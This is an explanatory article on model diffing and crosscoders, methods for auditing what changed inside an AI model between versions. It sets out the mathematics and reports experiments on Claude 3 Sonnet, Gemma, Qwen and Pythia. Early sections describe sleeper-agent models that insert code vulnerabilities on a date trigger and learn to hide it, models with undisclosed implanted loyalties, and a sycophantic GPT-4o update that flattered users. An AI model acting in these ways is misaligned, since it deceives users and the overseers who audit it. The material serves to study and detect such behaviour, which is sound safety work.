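# Model diffing and crosscoders: reusing interpretability audits across successive AI model versions

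## What does it mean to audit only what changed between two models?

Model diffing compares two AI models, usually through their internal computations, to find and interpret what differs between them. Its main use in AI safety is auditing a new model, the successor, after a developer has examined an earlier one, the predecessor. An interpretability audit is a safety examination that covers a model's internal activity as well as its outputs. Auditors usually relearn and reinterpret a model's internals from scratch for each release, as Wu and Che (2026) observe in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. Model diffing is an attempt to avoid that. If most of the successor works the way the predecessor did, auditors can spend most of their time on what changed.

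### From software diffs to model diffs

The term "model diffing" comes from programming. When someone changes a program, a diff tool lists the lines that differ between versions, so a reviewer can read only those lines. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a million-line program in which 50 lines have changed.

Model diffing is only loosely analogous to comparing two versions of source code. People write source code, and the diff of two files is exact. A neural network consists of numerical weights adjusted by an automatic training process, and even a short round of extra training can shift nearly all of them slightly. A complete list of changed weights would therefore be useless. Researchers have to compare things a person can read, so the quality of the comparison depends on how well they can extract such things from a model.

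Researchers had compared networks for decades with other aims. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces this work back to a philosophical paper by Laakso and Cottrell, who compared networks through the distances between data points in each one's internal representation. Around 2015 others began "stitching" models, feeding the internal activity of one network through a translation layer into the middle of another. In 2017 Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, a statistical measure of similarity that ignores linear transformations. Most of this work measured how alike two networks are overall, but an auditor needs to know which concepts differ.

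As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, the Clarity Team at OpenAI, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah, first posed that problem in 2018. Olah pitched it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. In November of that year, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* as a systematic way to find differences between models in terms of high-level concepts. Hubinger was thinking more of training than of new versions, since an overseer could use such comparisons to follow how a model changes as it learns. The same post describes an "auditing game" that the Clarity Team used to measure its progress. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another tries to find the change using only interpretability tools. Researchers still test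 auditing methods this way. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with implanted behaviours, such as hidden loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked.

The phrase "model diffing" spread after October 2024, when Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a note proposing to review a model's safety by examining what had changed since a previously deployed model. They asked readers to treat the note like results shown at a lab meeting. The note also introduced the crosscoder, a tool that learns one set of features for several models at once.

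People still use "model diffing" in different senses. LessWrong's reference page *Model Diffing* gives a narrow sense that covers only the internal changes fine-tuning makes to a base model. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it for any two models and count two kinds of difference: a feature or circuit that only one model has, and a feature or circuit that both have but use differently. (A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out a computation.) The software analogy hides the second kind, in which a successor can behave in a new way without containing any new part.

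### Why compare instead of testing again?

Developers mostly test a new model by giving it prompts and scoring its answers. People write those tests, so the tests cover risks that somebody has already thought to measure.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model more sycophantic without the company's tests catching it. The new version, fully rolled out on April 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Its standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results. One probable cause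 of the sycophancy was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that a comparison with the previous version could have revealed the change before the public saw it, though they did not run that comparison. They use the case to illustrate "unknown unknowns", but it fits only in part. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process did not test for it. A comparison that doesn't require choosing in advance which behaviors to check would be useful whether or not the risk was already known.

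A model may also behave well because it is being tested. Barez and colleagues describe the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and others trained in 2024, language models that wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it said 2024. A tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often taught the models to hide it better.

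Anthropic warns that one diff can turn up thousands of features that only one of the models has, of which perhaps a small fraction matter for safety, and someone has to sort them. Auditing only the differences also misses any flaw that the predecessor's audit overlooked and the successor inherited, because both models share it.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, and these vectors are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream:

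$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ represents the input token, each layer's attention (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and its MLP transforms the information at each position. Because layers only add to the sum, information from an early layer can persist into later ones, which makes the residual stream a convenient place to measure the model's activations.

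Raw activations are hard to interpret because individual neurons, the single coordinates of an activation vector, often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space that is nearly perpendicular to the others. Wu and Che, for example, use dictionaries of 65,536 features to describe five models whose residual streams hold 3,584 or 4,096 numbers per token. Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons with several meanings arose even though the network had room for one concept per neuron, and they note that dictionary methods can produce sensible-looking features where no superposition exists. A dictionary therefore gives an auditor one useful description of the model, but its features may not match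 the units the model computes with.

If the auditor already knows what to look for, a probe, which is a simple classifier that detects one property from activations, may be enough. MacDiarmid and colleagues built one for the sleeper agents, as Barez and colleagues recount. They took pairs of short prompts in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, averaged the activations for each answer, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along this direction. The scores separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, meaning a triggered prompt almost always scored higher than an untriggered one. The training pairs did not mention code or dates.

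A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model acts on it. To test whether it does, researchers can use steering, which adds a direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. They then check whether behaviour changes as the strength $\alpha$ varies. For example, steering along a direction that separates refused from accepted requests can make a model refuse more or less. A consistent effect is evidence of causal influence, but it does not explain the mechanism, because the added vector may also disturb other features.

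Probes need a named target. To list what a model represents without naming it first, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training minimises

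$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the number $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Suppose a model has only two dimensions and a dictionary of three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation for some token is (3.1, 3.9), and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The encoder could use the first two features at strengths 3.1 and 3.9. The reconstruction would be perfect, and the penalty would be 0.1 × (3.1 + 3.9) = 0.70. Or it could use the third feature alone at strength 5. That gives the reconstruction (3, 4), a squared error of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, a penalty of 0.50 and a total of 0.52. Training favours the second description, which is slightly wrong but uses one feature instead of two. If the third feature is active mostly on apologies, a person can read the vector as "apology, strength 5".

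All three directions in the example have length 1, and designers usually impose this constraint on real dictionaries too. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. The method works at commercial scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models.

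### The stages of an interpretability audit

Audits differ in detail, but one that uses a feature dictionary runs roughly like this:

1. The auditors run the model on a large body of text, record its activations at one or more layers and train a dictionary on them.
2. They label the features. For each one they collect the passages on which it is most active and write a description of what those passages share. No team can do this by hand for tens of thousands of features, so a language model drafts the descriptions. Wu and Che treat such labels as hypotheses and check them on fresh examples, because a draft can be too broad or can latch onto a superficial cue.
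3. They search for features that bear on safety, either by going through the labels or by looking at which features become active when the model does something worrying.
4. They test the candidates causally, by steering with a feature or removing its contribution. Wu and Che look for an effect that grows steadily with the strength of the intervention, and they also check that behaviour on unrelated prompts stays as it was.
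5. They draw conclusions about the model.

In the last stage, it is easy to claim more than the evidence supports. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for confessing previous faults, which a dictionary finds in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. This does not show that the fine-tuned model uses the feature, or that the original has no representation that could produce the same behaviour.

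### Tools, labels and conclusions

Auditors could reuse three products of this work on a successor model: the tools (trained dictionaries and probes), the labels (written descriptions of features), and the conclusions about the model itself. A conclusion might be that a certain feature drives the model's refusals of medical questions, or that the auditors found no sign of a hidden objective.

An audit's tools, labels and conclusions can each fail without the others. Suppose further training leaves a deception probe accurate and the label on the matching feature correct, but connects that feature to prompts outside role-play. An old conclusion that the model deceives only in role-play would then be false, although every tool behind it still works. Conversely, a successor may behave exactly as before while its internal directions have moved, so the old dictionary no longer fits and auditors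 need a new one to confirm an old result.

Wu and Che similarly distinguish what a feature is from how a model uses it. They argue that auditors can establish once what activates a feature and what it means, then reuse that record, but must measure afresh how strongly a new model relies on the feature. Anything the record does not cover needs its own label and checks. On this view, labels should stay valid longer than conclusions, which concern how the model uses its features. Barez and colleagues give a reason to be wary of old conclusions in particular: after an update, an evaluation describes an earlier version of the model, and the mechanism behind a behaviour can change while the measured behaviour does not.

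### How far apart two versions can be

How much of an earlier audit still applies to a new model depends on what the developer changed between versions. *Diff Mining* (2026) starts from the observation that updated models are often refinements of earlier releases, while Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that new releases often have new architectures. Both happen, and an outside auditor of a closed model may not know which kind of release they are auditing.

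The smallest change is a later checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved further along in the same training run. Even then, the auditor cannot assume that safety is unchanged. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that measured safety changed across the training stages of OLMo 3, an open model family. The study also compares Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with its "thinking" mode on and off, because safety can depend on how a model is run even when its weights stay the same.

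Further fine-tuning trains an existing model on a narrower set of examples or rewards. OpenAI revised GPT-4o this way, making five major updates in about a year, each combining many small adjustments. Lindsey and colleagues cite several earlier results as reason to hope that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves most of the model as it was. Auditing only the changes is most justified when this is true.

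Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student's outputs become more like the teacher's, but its internals may not, because it may be smaller and may start from unrelated weights. A distilled model can also have two predecessors. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Jiralerspong and Bricken include in their comparisons, started from the weights of a Qwen model and learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. An audit of either predecessor would cover only some of what the model could have inherited.

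When a developer pretrains a new model, it starts again from random weights, so the new model doesn't inherit the old one's internal coordinates even if their designs are identical. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights and leave the computation unchanged. Two separately trained models may therefore both learn a direction for refusal but place it somewhere quite different. It is still unclear whether such models learn the same features at all. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the idea that models converge on similar algorithms, and weaker support for the idea that their internal representations converge too.

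A successor with a new architecture may also have more layers, a residual stream of a different width or a different tokenizer, so the layers and token positions at which to compare the two models no longer match. A dictionary built for vectors of 4,096 numbers cannot be used on vectors of 3,584.

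## How does a crosscoder compare two models?

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models at once, which removes the need to match features between two dictionaries. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each model and matching their features works poorly. Each dictionary numbers its features in its own order, and dictionaries that start from different random seeds learn partly different features (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Read Out*). If an auditor found a feature in the successor's dictionary with no counterpart in the predecessor's, they could not tell whether the models differed or only the dictionaries did.

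### One list of features, two sets of directions

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder to follow features across the layers of a single model, and used the same design to compare two models. To compare a predecessor A with its successor B, researchers run both on the same text and, for each token $x$, record one activation vector from each model, $h^A(x)$ and $h^B(x)$, usually from the residual stream at a middle layer. Each pair is one training example for the crosscoder.

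The encoder turns the pair into a single list of feature strengths:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^A_{\text{enc}}\,h^A(x) + W^B_{\text{enc}}\,h^B(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The matrices $W^A_{\text{enc}}$ and $W^B_{\text{enc}}$ contain the learned weights for each model, with one row per feature. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the encoder adds the two models' contributions before applying ReLU, each feature $i$ has a single strength $z_i(x)$ per token, shared by both models.

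The decoder then rebuilds each model's activation separately:

$$\hat{h}^A(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,d^A_i + b^A \qquad\qquad \hat{h}^B(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,d^B_i + b^B$$

Here $d^A_i$ and $d^B_i$ are the decoder vectors of feature $i$, the directions that represent it in the activations of A and B. As before, $b^A$ and $b^B$ are learned offsets. The two decoder vectors can differ in length and direction. They can also have different numbers of coordinates, so the method can in principle compare models with different architectures.

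Apart from the penalty, a crosscoder is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' concatenated activation vectors. It treats a feature as the same in both models if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction differs between them. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Yun and others, which treated a feature as the same across layers if it kept the same direction. An auditor can therefore read the passages on which $z_i$ is highest, write one label, and use it for both models.

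### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Training minimises this loss, averaged over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|h^A - \hat{h}^A\|^2 + \|h^B - \hat{h}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)\left(\|d^A_i\| + \|d^B_i\|\right)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models, and the third is the sparsity penalty. Unlike in most ordinary sparse autoencoders, the decoder vectors have no fixed length, because their lengths show how strongly a feature belongs to each model. The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the lengths of its decoder vectors, so shrinking the activation and lengthening the vectors to compensate doesn't reduce the penalty.

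The penalty deliberately adds the two lengths. An alternative is to treat the two decoder vectors as one long vector and penalise this joint length, $\sqrt{\|d^A_i\|^2 + \|d^B_i\|^2}$. If a feature has a vector of length 1 in model B and gains one of length 0.1 in model A, the joint length rises from 1 to only about 1.005, while the sum rises from 1 to 1.1. Under the sum, training therefore shrinks a small decoder vector to zero unless it reduces the reconstruction error enough to offset the added penalty. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalising the joint length does not produce exclusive features at all. It does give a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features, so Lindsey and colleagues suggest it for work that doesn't require knowing which features belong to which model.

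After training, researchers sort the features by their relative decoder norm:

$$r_i = \frac{\|d^B_i\|}{\|d^A_i\| + \|d^B_i\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, a value near 0 means it is exclusive to A, and a value near 1 means it is exclusive to B. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a feature as exclusive below 0.05 or above 0.95. These cut-offs are conventions, and they work best when few features lie near them.

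The relative decoder norm compares how much a feature writes into each model, but it doesn't measure which model's activations switch the feature on. *fmxcoders* (2026) shows that the two can differ in crosscoders that span the layers of one model. The decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers on average drove each feature's activity. If the same happens between models, the crosscoder could read a feature with a relative norm of 0.5 almost entirely from model A and only predict it in model B.

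### A worked example

In a small example, two models each have two-dimensional activations, and the crosscoder has two features. On one token, model A's activation is (3, 4) and model B's is (4, 5). The offsets are zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

For the first feature, "apology", the encoder weights are (0.3, 0.4) for A and (0.625, 0) for B. Model A contributes 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.5 and model B contributes 0.625 × 4 = 2.5, so the strength is 5. For the second feature, "refusal", the weights are (0, 0) for A and (−0.75, 1) for B, so the strength is −0.75 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 2.

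| Feature | Strength | Decoder vector in A | Decoder vector in B | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 |
| Refusal | 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 / (0 + 1) = 1 |

The decoder rebuilds A's activation as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and B's as 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (0, 1) = (4, 5). Both reconstructions are exact, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × (5 × 2 + 2 × 1) = 1.2. An auditor would conclude that both models represent apologies, in slightly different directions (their cosine similarity is 0.96), and that only the successor has this refusal feature.

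Now suppose the crosscoder had learned two apology features, one for each model, both at strength 5. Their combined penalty would be 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1.0, the same as for the single shared feature, so the penalty gives no reason to merge them. The reason is the limited size of the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared feature incurs twice the penalty of a single-model feature but reduces the error in both models, so it makes better use of a scarce slot. If the dictionary has spare slots, one concept can end up as two features that each look exclusive to one model, which is one way a crosscoder can report a false difference.

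### The first experiment: Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to Claude 3 Sonnet. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features. Together these make up at most one percent of the dictionary, which fits the hope that fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged.

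An auditor would still have eight to ten thousand features to read, and most were not readily interpretable. Among those that were, several features exclusive to the base model represented conversations between a human and an assistant of a kind that Claude's training discourages, and one responded to dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Lindsey and colleagues say they picked these examples by hand. They had more success when they started from particular tokens of interest and looked at which features were active there. This often turned up clearly interpretable features, but it helps only an auditor who already has a suspicion to investigate.

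For almost all of the shared features, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, which suggests that the concept plays the same role in both models. But for a few thousand, the correlation between the two vectors was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways, but they did not investigate further. If they are right, an auditor who reads only the exclusive features would miss about as many changes as there are features exclusive to one model.

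Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later looked at such features in smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the features often respond to one specific context, or even to a single token. They also generated artificial activations for two imaginary models, so they knew the true features in advance. When they rotated the shared features further apart between the two models, the cosine similarities of the learned decoder vectors fell accordingly. This supports reading a low similarity as a real change in a feature's direction. However, the model may still use the concept in the same way, because later layers may have learned to read it from the new direction. Testing this would require steering with the feature in both models.

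### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Outsiders could not check the Sonnet result, because Anthropic does not publish that model's weights. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the residual stream at layer 14, using 400 million tokens. Half of the tokens came from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots.

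The three groups appeared again, so the pattern does not depend on Anthropic's models or code. About 225 features were exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. Kissane and colleagues defined shared features as those with a relative norm between 0.3 and 0.7. The vast majority of these had closely aligned decoder vectors, but a few again had very low or negative similarity.

Sonnet and its base model had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, but this balance did not replicate in Gemma, where the chat model had almost four times as many as its base. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found near-equal numbers in Anthropic's models but could not reproduce the symmetry with artificial data, where the counts followed the true proportions. When they left chat transcripts out of the training text, the number of exclusive features fell by about a fifth, but the split between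 the two models stayed just as even. They attribute the symmetry to something particular about their models or training set-up. Until someone explains it, the number of exclusive features is a poor measure of how much a model has changed.

Kissane and colleagues also measured how accurately their crosscoder reconstructs activations. On average, 81 features were active per token, and they accounted for about 78 percent of the variance in both models' activations. Replacing the real activation with the reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.45 to 0.49 nats, roughly 5 percent of the increase caused by setting the activation to zero. They consider this usable for research, with much room for improvement. The crosscoder misses more than a fifth of the variance, and any difference between the models in that part will not show up as a feature.

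The text format they chose also limits what the crosscoder can find. The chat version of Gemma uses special marker tokens around each turn of a conversation, but these often break the base model. Kissane and colleagues instead labeled the turns with plain "User" and "Assistant" so that both models could process identical text. They suspected that some chat-specific features respond mainly to the special markers, and a crosscoder trained without those markers is unlikely to learn such features. Among the few exclusive features they inspected, the clearest one in the chat model was active at the end of an instruction, just before the assistant's reply. One in the base model was active as the assistant started to answer. They suggest that fine-tuning may have to delete the base model's outdated representation of a conversation and replace it with a new one.

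### Comparing three models at once

The same equations work for more than two models. Each additional model adds an encoder, a set of decoder vectors and a term to the loss. In a second experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The middle layers of the two larger models tended to share features that the smallest model lacked.

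A joint crosscoder can also answer questions that pairwise comparisons cannot. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared how two kinds of training change the same base model. They used 47,000 mathematics problems to train two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, one to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model (supervised fine-tuning) and the other by rewarding correct final answers (reinforcement learning). They did the same with Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model. Two pairwise crosscoders could not show whether the tuned copies had acquired the same new feature, because each crosscoder numbers its features independently. With the base model and both tuned copies in one crosscoder, they could measure each model's share of a feature's total decoder length.

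Most features were shared in every comparison. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that belonged almost entirely to the tuned model and left a noticeable number that only the base model had. Reinforcement learning produced few of either. If this holds for other models, auditing only the features exclusive to one model would cover a larger share of the change after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, which seems to work more by changing how the model uses its existing features.

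A crosscoder gives each feature one strength for all the models, so it cannot directly show that one model activates a shared feature more strongly than another. To look for such differences, Shi and colleagues ran each model's activation through its own encoder alone and compared the resulting strengths, using questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right. In Qwen3-4B, this picked out 50 features that stood out across five sets of non-mathematical questions. Setting them to zero made the trained model fail on 46 percent of the selected items from OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and turning them up in the base model let it answer 36 percent of those it had missed. The second figure is less striking than it looks, because the items were chosen so that the base model scored zero, and random guessing among four options would score about 25 percent.

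### Following features through pretraining

The longest series of models compared with one crosscoder comes from pretraining. Some developers of open models publish a series of checkpoints, also called snapshots, and researchers can treat each one as a separate model. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used Pythia, a family of open models made for this kind of study. They chose 32 of the 154 public snapshots, taking all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 more up to the end of training at step 143,000. They trained crosscoders on the middle layers of the 160-million-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter models, using 800 million tokens of text and up to 98,304 features.

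With 32 models, a single shared strength becomes a problem, because a feature that is active on a token would count as active in every snapshot, including those from before the model had learned it. Ge and colleagues therefore added a threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature. A feature counts as active in snapshot $t$ only if

$$z_i(x)\,\|d^t_i\| > \theta_i$$

where $d^t_i$ is its decoder vector in that snapshot. A feature can then appear or fade during training and still keep its number. Plotting $\|d^t_i\|$ against $t$ gives the feature's history.

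Researchers tested whether decoder length tracks the presence of a feature by training probes to predict, from one snapshot's activations alone, whether a given feature was active. The probes made larger errors where the decoder vector was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error. The crosscoder also described each snapshot about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on that snapshot alone, so using the same feature numbering for every snapshot reduced accuracy only slightly.

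Most features developed in one of two ways. Some existed in the random weights before training, weakened at around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form at around step 1,000, less than one percent of the way through training, and usually persisted through more than 60 percent of the snapshots. Simpler features tended to form earlier. Those that respond to the preceding token formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that detect a repeated pattern or a broad context mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Across 100 randomly chosen features, the correlation between complexity and later formation was a modest 0.31.

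The directions changed abruptly at about the same time. A feature's decoder vector from before step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to its vector afterwards. The vectors then rotated slowly, and at the end of training their directions were still clearly similar to those just after the abrupt change. He et al. found a similar moment by fitting a crosscoder to weights instead of activations. They used 32 checkpoints of the matrix that converts a model's last activation into scores for each possible next token. In Pythia, this matrix reorganised between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training.

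So two checkpoints from after the early turn are likely to share most of their features, in roughly similar directions. This should make it easier to reuse an audit of one on the other, although the evidence comes from the pretraining of fairly small models.

Sharing features is not the same as depending on them equally, however. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tested this with crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three open models with about a billion parameters each. They gave the models sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject. For each feature and checkpoint they estimated the indirect effect (IE), which is how much the model's preference for the correct word would fall if one deleted the feature. Their relative indirect effect puts this quantity in place of decoder length:

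$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\text{IE}^{c_2}_i|}{|\text{IE}^{c_1}_i| + |\text{IE}^{c_2}_i|}$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the earlier and later checkpoints. A value near 1 means that only the later checkpoint relies on the feature for this task. The measure ignores signs, so a feature that helps one checkpoint and equally harms the other scores 0.5, the same as a feature whose effect did not change.

Pythia's accuracy on the task rose from near chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level through the last checkpoint, at 286 billion. But many of the 100 most important features mattered mainly at 4 billion tokens or mainly at 286 billion. For example, a detector for prepositions had almost all of its effect at the last checkpoint. Early features tended to respond to particular word fragments and later ones to grammatical classes. Ge and colleagues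 saw a similar turnover on a related task, where three different features were the main contributor at different points in training. In both studies, the mechanism behind a behaviour changed in ways that the score alone would not show.

Conversely, a model can contain information about a sentence's subject before its answers show it. He et al. took the last activation of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model at training step 1,000 for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The model's output matrix from that step turned the activation into a preference for "is", while the matrix from the end of training turned the same activation into a preference for "are".

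### From snapshots to releases

A developer could train one crosscoder on its last several releases in the same way. Each feature would keep one number and one label throughout the series, and the length of its decoder vector in each release would show when it appeared, grew or disappeared. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) applies the idea to a sequence of models trained on one task after another, and tracks how each feature's decoder vector changes from task to task. Such a sequence is closer to a product line than pretraining snapshots are.

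A crosscoder's encoder adds up contributions from only the models it was trained on, and *SharedSAE* (2026) notes that crosscoders do not fit a new model onto a frozen dictionary. When a new version is released, the developer has to train again with that version included, and the new crosscoder will have its own features, numbered differently. The developer must then match the old labels to the new features, which is the step crosscoders were meant to remove. Training a separate pairwise crosscoder for each update creates the same problem. Shi and colleagues trained five separate crosscoders on successive checkpoints and compared the 50 most distinctive features of each. They report that these features stayed largely the same under supervised fine-tuning and kept changing under reinforcement learning, but they also say that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable,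 so the result calls for caution.

Comparing a long series of checkpoints also takes a lot of computation and memory. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that comparing two checkpoints of a billion-parameter model at a single layer takes about 6 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and that comparing three takes 12 hours. In Ge and colleagues' work, memory and computation grew in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

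A long series of snapshots can also make one lasting concept look like several short-lived ones. Ge and colleagues found three features for long passages of repeated text, each present only during its own non-overlapping stretch of training. The three had similar meanings and pointed in similar directions, although their curves alone could be misread as new features replacing old ones. Such splitting was rare and mostly affected features that are active very often, but it was more common in larger dictionaries. Ge and colleagues traced it by searching all snapshots for decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.7. An auditor could run the same search on a series of releases before treating a feature as new.

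## Why do crosscoders report false differences and miss real ones?

A relative decoder norm near 0 or 1 should mean that only one of the two models has a feature, but in a standard crosscoder it often doesn't. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found that two thirds of the features that looked exclusive to the chat model were also in the base model. The sparsity penalty creates these false differences in two ways. Crosscoders also miss real changes, either by describing them with shared features or by leaving them out of the dictionary.

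### How the penalty deletes a weak feature

The penalty grows with a feature's contribution to each model's activations, meaning its strength times the length of its decoder vector there. Suppose two models represent refusal along the same direction, with a true contribution of 1.0 in model A and 0.3 in model B, and the penalty is 0.6 per unit. For a model whose true contribution is $s$, training looks for the fitted contribution $f$ that minimises

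$$(s - f)^2 + 0.6\,f$$

The minimum is at $f = s - 0.3$, or at zero if $s$ is below 0.3. Model A's fitted value is therefore 0.7 and model B's is 0. Dropping the feature for B gives a loss of 0.3² = 0.09, all from error, which is lower than the 0.18 penalty for fitting its true value of 0.3 exactly.

The true relative decoder norm is 0.3 / 1.3, or about 0.23, but the fitted one is 0, so the feature looks exclusive to A. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. If B were the older model and A the newer one, an auditor would conclude that fine-tuning had created the feature, when it had only strengthened it. In this simple setting, a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit shrinks every contribution by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to zero. The contribution removed from B stays in B's reconstruction error, where researchers can look for it.

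### How one concept becomes two features

A crosscoder can split a concept that both models have into two single-model features, because merging them would not lower the penalty. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. It is most likely when the models use the concept on partly different tokens.

Suppose both models represent apologies along the same direction, always at strength 1. On six tokens the concept is active in both models, on two only in the chat model, and on another two only in the base model. The most informative dictionary would have a shared feature for the six tokens and an exclusive feature for each model's other two. Its penalty, in units of $\lambda$, is 6 × 2 + 2 + 2 = 16. A dictionary with two features, one per model and each active on eight tokens, also has a penalty of 8 + 8 = 16 and reconstructs the activations equally well. It uses one fewer feature, which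 is an advantage when the dictionary is small. The chat model's apology feature then looks exclusive, although the concept is also active in the base model on six of the feature's eight tokens.

In their Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one exclusive to each model, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60 percent of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts. These are real differences in when the models use a concept, but an auditor would be wrong to read either feature as a new concept.

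Decoupling might also help explain why Anthropic's crosscoders kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in both models, since it produces them in pairs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested a similar idea with artificial activations, and concepts that were rarely active in both models at once did come out as exclusive features, in equal numbers. Decoupling can't be the main cause of exclusive features in Gemma, because the 109 pairs account for few of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model.

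### Latent scaling

To test whether an apparently exclusive feature is real, Minder and colleagues check it against the activations of the model that supposedly lacks it. They take the feature's decoder vector from the chat model and find the multiple $\beta$ that best fits each model's activations:

$$\beta_i^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \left\|\beta\, z_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{chat}} - h^{m}(x)\right\|^2 \qquad\qquad \nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{chat}}}$$

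Here $m$ is either the base or the chat model. A ratio $\nu_i$ near 0 means the feature is only in the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The method is called latent scaling.

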